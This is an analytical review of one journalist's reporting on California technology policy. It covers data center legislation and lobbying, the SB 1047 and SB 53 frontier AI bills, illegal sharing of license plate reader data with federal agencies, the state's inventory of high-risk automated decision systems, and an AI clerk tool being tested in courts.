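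Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at the consumer group The Utility Reform Network, told the reporters that utilities spread the cost of expanding transmission lines across everyone who uses the grid, so households help pay for lines that data centers need. Three of the new bills, SB 886, SB 1168 and AB 2383, would shift those costs toward the data centers. Three others, AB 1577, AB 2469 and AB 2619, were about disclosing or estimating water use. SB 887 would require environmental reviews for all data center projects, with faster approval for those that met conservation standards.

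Business groups replied that the bills would hold back innovation, tie up critical infrastructure in red tape and treat data centers worse than other construction. Ahmad Thomas, who runs the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, attributed the public debate to "strong anti-AI sentiment."

The reporters' analysis of lobbying filings for the first half of 2026 doesn't quite support the story's opening claim that companies are "flooding Sacramento with cash" to stop or weaken the bills. California requires lobbyists' clients to report their total spending each quarter, not their spending on each bill. The story names Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), a utility, as the biggest spender, with $2.86 million between April and June. But PG&E said less than 5% of this, or less than about $143,000, went to data center issues. Amazon's $500,000 covered 33 pieces of legislation. Anthropic spent nearly $90,000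 and said it neither supported nor opposed any specific bill.

The Data Center Coalition, which represents Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, is the clearest case of spending against the bills. It spent roughly $60,000 and opposed nearly every one. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta did not appear in the filings as lobbying on data centers directly. The evidence is therefore good on who lobbied and through which groups, but thin on how much they spent on these bills. To their credit, Ortiz and Johnson explain the reporting rule and print PG&E's answer, so a careful reader can work this out.

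All seven bills passed, and Newsom signed them on September 21. Ortiz covered the signing without Johnson in *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026). Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026), citing the governor's announcement, reported that the new laws make data centers pay for their share of grid upgrades and the water infrastructure their projects need. The laws also rule out blanket exemptions from environmental review.

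On the day the CalMatters story appeared, lawmakers announced a compromise on SB 886 and AB 2383 that Newsom had taken part in negotiating. Pillsbury, a law firm that advised clients on the deal, described it as placing large data centers under separate connection and pricing rules meant to keep the centers' costs off other customers' bills. The compromise therefore kept the central aim of the legislation, though lobbying may have affected the details.

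### Catastrophic risk in SB 1047 and SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote two bills on frontier AI, the most advanced models. The first, SB 1047, would have required developers to test whether models costing over $100 million could enable mass casualties, major cyberattacks or attacks on infrastructure. Johnson covered it at length in *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (The Markup, August 2024).

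Catastrophic risk takes up very little of that story. One item in a list describes the required tests, and one sentence reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, believes advanced AI could contribute to human extinction. Johnson names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent researchers, as supporters but doesn't give their reasons. He explains what companies would have to test for, but not why anyone thinks a model might help to build a weapon or how likely that is. The omission matters because the case for the bill depended on those points.

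Present harms get hardly any more space. The story mentions discrimination only when describing an earlier law that lets workers talk about it despite nondisclosure agreements. More than a third of the story is about whistleblowers, and most of the rest covers costs, open-source software and legal liability. The whistleblower material was useful because Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about those protections in their long letters to lawmakers. Kokotajlo told Johnson that the bill would have prevented or exposed a safety violation in 2022, when Microsoft released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. That is doubtful, because the protections were for reporting models capable of critical harm, and nothing in the story indicates that this was one.

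Johnson also examined a startup letter's claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. He traced it to a provision making it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing. Wiener removed the perjury penalty three days after the story ran, according to a legislative summary by Bustamante. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16, and the Senate approved it again, 30–9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, partly because its cost threshold excluded cheaper models that could still be harmful.

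TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that eight members of Congress from California drew a sharper contrast between future and present dangers, complaining that SB 1047 largely ignored "demonstrable AI risks" such as discrimination and job losses. Johnson's own preference is clearer from the bills he covers. His author page at The Markup includes stories on legislation against personalized price discrimination and electricity rate hikes that subsidize data centers. In a May 2026 story for Times of San Diego, he returned to pricing and asked why bans were suddenly gaining support.

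Johnson's explainer on SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, is much shorter and necessarily mostly about catastrophe. *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* gives the bill's threshold as 50 or more people killed or injured, or over $1 billion in damage, and notes that only companies making at least $500 million a year must comply. Johnson writes, in his own wording, that AI researchers want whistleblower protections because of how AI can "amplify existing inequality" and because of "hypothetical" ways it may harm people in the future. Disasters that haven't happened are hypothetical, but the word also makes them sound unlikely, and the explainer gives no evidence of how likely they are.

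Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor. Johnson had written that the bill would give the public and company insiders an "easy way to alert authorities" to dangerous AI, which was too generous a description of what it offered insiders. An investigation by the San Francisco Public Press found that many of the people who have spoken out about unsafe practices at AI companies could still have been fired or sued despite the new law. Some had job titles the law didn't cover, and others had caught the problem before it hurt anyone.

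## Reporting on how California police and state agencies use AI

In two investigations for CalMatters, Johnson checked whether officials were following the law by comparing its rules with records of what they had done. One was about police who searched license plate data for federal agents, and the other was about California's state government, which reported no high-risk automated decision systems.

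### License plate searches for federal agents

An automated license plate reader is a camera system that records passing vehicles' plates, times and places in a searchable database. San Diego has about 500 of the cameras. In *Why are CA police illegally sharing license plate data with federal agencies?* (2025), a KPBS radio interview with Johnson and KPBS reporter Gustavo Solis, Solis said that so many cameras could reveal where people shop and when they leave home. Police mostly talk about using the cameras to find stolen cars and solve crimes. Less than 1% of searches in San Diego were successful, according to the city's figures, though police there credited the system with recovering about 350 vehicles.

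Senate Bill 34, a 2015 law, bars state and local police from sharing this data with federal or out-of-state agencies. Once the data leaves California, the state can't control how it is used, and officials elsewhere might use it against immigrants or women seeking abortions. The law allows sharing only with "another public agency, and only as otherwise permitted by law," according to Bloomberg Law's *License Plate Data Sharing Prompts California to Sue City* (2025). In 2022 the city attorney of Escondido, near San Diego, argued that police in other states count as public agencies, inewsource (2025) reported. Attorney General Rob Bonta and the law's sponsor disagree, and Escondido changed its practice.

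In 2023 civil liberties groups found that 71 California agencies had broken the law. Bonta issued guidance later that year noting that police must state a purpose every time they search the data, and those stated purposes made Johnson's investigation possible.

Riverside County's cameras run on a system from Flock, a company that serves police in thousands of communities. The county sheriff's office used the system to generate an audit report, which listed 491,000 searches of Riverside's data by county deputies and other police agencies between April 28 and May 30, 2025. Oakland Privacy, an anti-surveillance group, obtained the report and gave it to CalMatters.

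Johnson and his colleague Mohamed Al Elew looked at the purposes officers had typed in for their searches. Many had entered "HSI," for Homeland Security Investigations, a unit of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), or "CBP," for Customs and Border Protection. Their Markup article *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE* reported that police had violated state law more than 100 times in a month. The Los Angeles police were among those who searched on behalf of ICE. The sheriff's departments of Orange and San Diego counties had also run searches for Customs and Border Protection or the Border Patrol.

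This is good evidence, because the officers wrote the entries themselves and had no obvious reason to invent a federal connection. But an entry doesn't prove that an officer passed on the results. Johnson was more careful on KPBS later that month. He said "we believe" HSI stood for Homeland Security Investigations, and when Solis suggested that San Diego deputies had been searching on behalf of federal agencies, he replied, "that's the impression we got." The article's unqualified statement that police broke the law also depends on Bonta's reading of Senate Bill 34.

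More than 64,000 other searches, about 13% of the total, had vague purposes such as "investigation" or "criminal justice." Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy found these more disturbing than the open references to federal agencies because they could conceal a federal search. Johnson told KPBS that about a dozen searches, apparently by San Diego County deputies, mentioned Air Bud, a 1997 Disney film. The vague entries are evidence of poor record-keeping, not of illegal sharing, but they mean the count of 100 is probably a minimum, because it would miss a search that an officer ran for ICE and labeled "investigation." Johnson also pointed out that the records covered only one county for one month.

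### Riverside's reply and the number of agencies

Published versions of the story differ on how many agencies ran searches for ICE. LAist's *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE*, an early version, gives 11 agencies, names Riverside among them and notes that its sheriff's office had not responded. The later version, which inewsource republished under Johnson's and Al Elew's bylines, gives 10 agencies, nine of them in Southern California, and omits Riverside.

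The difference appears to come from the sheriff's reply. Riverside deputies had logged four searches with the purpose "hsinvest." The sheriff's office told CalMatters that these were for one or more narcotics investigations and did not involve a federal agency. It also acknowledged that some deputies' stated purposes "may not align with our policy." The log doesn't show whether the office's explanation is true, so it was reasonable to take Riverside off the list, and 10 is the right figure to cite. But neither inewsource's copy nor The Markup's copy has a correction note, and The Markup still accuses Riverside in its subheading of repeatedly sharing data with federal agencies.

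In its reply, Riverside's office also admitted that it shares license plate data with federal agencies for criminal investigations, such as narcotics and human trafficking cases, though not for immigration enforcement. The reporters could have made more of this, because Bonta reads Senate Bill 34 as having no exception for criminal cases. San Diego's city police had disclosed 62 instances of sharing with federal agencies in 2024, none of them for immigration, and stopped after Bonta's office told them they were probably breaking the law. By that standard, Riverside's general practice looks illegal even if its four searches were not.

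The Los Angeles police declined to answer questions about the searches, and the Orange County sheriff did not respond. The San Diego County sheriff promised an internal review, but Johnson had heard nothing more by the time of the KPBS interview.

### Lawsuits and failed bills

Similar evidence soon emerged in Northern California. In July 2025, ABC7 News' *SF and Oakland police illegally shared license plate data with federal agencies* reported The San Francisco Standard's findings that police in both cities had shared data with agencies including the FBI.

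Brian Hofer, a former chair of Oakland's privacy commission, had told Johnson and Al Elew that the attorney general needed to start suing. On October 3, 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued El Cajon, a city near San Diego, for sharing data with police in at least 26 other states. Mayor Bill Wells told CalMatters that the city was acting within the law, did not share data with ICE and received useful information about suspects in return. He called the concerns about immigrants and abortion patients a "liberal fantasy." There is little reason to credit the CalMatters story for the lawsuit, which concerned sharing with other states, not federal agents, and followed the city's refusal to stop when the state asked. The case was still in court in October 2026 (Coffey, 2026, *The legal battle between El Cajon and CA AG Rob Bonta*).

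State Senator Sabrina Cervantes had introduced Senate Bill 274 before the CalMatters investigation was published. The bill would have required police to delete most license plate data within 60 days and the state to audit police agencies. Lawmakers approved it in September 2025 amid reports of misuse, including the CalMatters investigation, according to LAist's *Newsom just vetoed a bill to regulate license plate readers*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it would impede criminal investigations.

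A 2026 bill, SB 1013, would have allowed police to use license plate data only to find suspects or missing people, among other requirements. At least 39 police agencies and officers' unions opposed it, LAist reported. It passed the Senate, but Assembly Majority Leader Cecilia Aguiar-Curry stopped it on August 31, the last day of the session. In *Watch and Wait*, Johnson (2026) counted this as the fifth straight year that California had failed to regulate the technology. The California State Sheriffs' Association told him it was glad, because the bill would have made the data less useful for solving crimes and clearing innocent people. KALW's *State legislature nixes bill that would have restricted sharing license plate data* (2026) cited the CalMatters investigation as background more than a year after the investigation came out.

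Some cities are acting without a new law. The Los Angeles Police Department, one of the agencies in the 2025 story, ended its contract with Flock in the summer of 2026, according to Lookout. More than 200 cities or police agencies nationwide ended license plate reader contracts that August.

Flock says it disables sharing with federal agencies by default and that ICE has no direct access to its system. Neither safeguard would stop a local officer with legitimate access from running the search, which is what Johnson and Al Elew described.

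Recent court decisions have made it harder for drivers to challenge the cameras. A California appeals court ruled in 2026 that people suing under Senate Bill 34 must show "actual harm." The ACLU and EFF asked the state Supreme Court to review that decision, arguing that mass collection of personal data is the harm the law was meant to prevent (King, 2026, *ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme Court to Recognize the Harm*). In October a judge dismissed a separate constitutional challenge to San Jose's warrantless searches (Menconi, 2026, *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*). If the "actual harm" rule stands, enforcing Senate Bill 34 will depend even more on the attorney general.

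### From zero high-risk systems to six

A 2023 law requires the California Department of Technology to list the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop or plan to buy. The department surveyed 204 agencies for its first inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (January 2025). Of the 198 that replied, none reported a high-risk system.

Johnson reported for CalMatters in May 2025 that this was hard to believe. The corrections department used COMPAS, software that scores prisoners and that researchers had found to be racially biased. During the 2020 holidays, the Employment Development Department had paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people after Thomson Reuters software scored their claims for fraud. A state analysis later found that about 600,000 of the claims were legitimate. Johnson wrote in the opening that the state had used the technology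 to "deny" benefits to 600,000 people, but "deny" is too strong a word for a pause.

Jonathan Porat, the technology department's chief technology officer, told Johnson that the department didn't know which algorithms agencies used and relied on the agencies to interpret the law. That explains the zero fairly well, because each agency decided whether its own software was risky and had to describe the software's data and safeguards if it said yes.

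Johnson also quoted an anonymous source who thought somebody was lying. Legislative staff had estimated that assessing similar systems under another bill would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which made little sense if the state had none. Porat suggested that agencies might have been thinking of future systems. The mismatch justified asking questions but was weaker evidence than the two systems Johnson could name.

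The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed both of those systems and four others in use:

| System | Agency | What it helps decide |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Which rehabilitation programs a prisoner needs |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Priority for classes, access to reentry programs and level of parole supervision |
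| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Penalties for parole violations and whether to end parole |
| Proctorio | California State University | Whether a student cheated in an online exam |
| Turnitin AI writing detection | California State University | Whether a student used AI to write an assignment |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment Development | Whether to ask an unemployment claimant for more information |

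A year earlier, the employment department had refused to tell Johnson whether it still used the fraud software, because the answer might help criminals. The inventory now names the product and describes how it ranks claims.

Johnson reported that the state attributed the increase to the technology department evaluating agencies' answers more thoroughly and meeting with them. This explains only part of the increase. The department interviewed agencies that had already reported a high-risk system, so the interviews were better suited to removing systems from the list than to finding missing ones. Agencies could also submit late reports, but the inventory doesn't explain why the corrections and employment departments changed their answers. Johnson's first story may have contributed to the increase, but the inventory doesn't confirm this.

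### How the definition determines the count

The law covers systems that "assist or replace human discretionary decisions" with "a legal or similarly significant effect," and lists housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice as examples. A system must also produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, and materially affect people. The law does not cover databases or calculators.

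The word "assist" matters most because, without it, every agency on the list could argue that a person makes the final decision. For instance, parole agents can override their software's recommendations, and Cal State requires human review before it disciplines a student Turnitin has flagged.

Human review can be a weak safeguard, though. The California Static Risk Assessment uses facts such as age, gender and past convictions to predict whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release. A prisoner with the top score of 5 can't join the community reentry programs. The corrections department can't change an automated score, so a prisoner who disputes one must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record. Johnson concentrated on the better-known COMPAS, which the state describes mainly as a way to match prisoners with programs. The risk assessment seems to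 have more direct consequences.

Six agencies reported high-risk systems and then withdrew them. Johnson counted six systems, but the inventory lists seven because the transportation department had two. Some withdrawals are easy to accept, since traffic research doesn't decide anything about a particular driver and the California Science Center had switched off the automated features of its cameras. The Department of Rehabilitation's reason deserves more scrutiny. It said its "data analytics and modeling" for case services only compiled data, which the law excludes.

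The inventory is also inconsistent about what it covers. It includes a tool in development that checks whether cannabis packaging appeals to children, although cannabis regulation isn't one of the law's examples, yet it suggests that tax systems might fall outside the categories. Johnson noted that it omits Cal State's ChatGPT contract and Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees. The omissions may have been proper, since a tool for drafting documents doesn't necessarily produce a score or recommendation about anyone.

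The total of six therefore depends heavily on how agencies read the law, and it doesn't show how many people each system affects. The law also covers ordinary statistical models, so the total is not quite a count of AI, despite the headline on Johnson's story. CalMatters is now compiling its own inventory, which will include local agencies missing from the state's list.

### AI clerks in California courts

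The 2023 law also exempts the courts. In May 2026 Johnson and Cayla Mihalovich reported on an AI tool used by two of the state's largest courts in *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk*, which the Pulitzer Center (2026) also published. The tool, made by Learned Hand, uses language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to research the law, summarize motions and draft orders. Los Angeles County's court had a contract for about $314,000, and six judges and their research attorneys were using the tool. Riverside County's court had a $10,000 agreement and had given access to seven attorneys, who mainly used it to draft research memos for judges.

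Both courts were mostly using the tool for civil and probate work, but the Los Angeles contract included a plan to test it in criminal and family cases. The contract allowed the tool to help with motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief after a conviction. District Attorney Nathan Hochman told the reporters that he didn't want to risk an AI error sending someone to prison or letting someone off.

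The most sensitive potential use of the tool was drafting tentative decisions on petitions under the Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge convictions or sentences they believe were racially biased. A Los Angeles judge, speaking anonymously, said two senior colleagues had told a lunch meeting that the tool could do this, and another judge remembered the presentation. Both the court's executive officer and Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, denied any plan to use it this way, but a court spokesperson later confirmed that the contract allowed it. Emails showed that Klapper had also mentioned the act to Riverside officials when suggesting possible uses for the tool. The evidence suggests there was interest in the idea but doesn't show that anyone decided to go ahead with it.

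Klapper argued that courts need AI to handle growing backlogs, and that bias in software can at least be tested. That is an advantage over a human clerk, but Learned Hand had not published its test results. The courts would not give detailed criteria for expanding the tool's use. But the reporters did not identify any case in which the tool made a mistake. Their examples of AI errors involved other products, used mostly by lawyers and people representing themselves.

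Litigants learn very little about this. Both courts' policies require disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document, so a judge could edit an AI draft or rely on an AI research memo without telling either side. Neither court would say whether people knew it was testing the tool on their cases. The Los Angeles court said it tested only on motions that judges had already decided, although the contract allowed tests on live cases. If so, the headline's warning that "you won't know if it's looking at your case" did not yet apply to live cases there. It fit Riverside better, where attorneys were using the tool on memos that help judges reach decisions.
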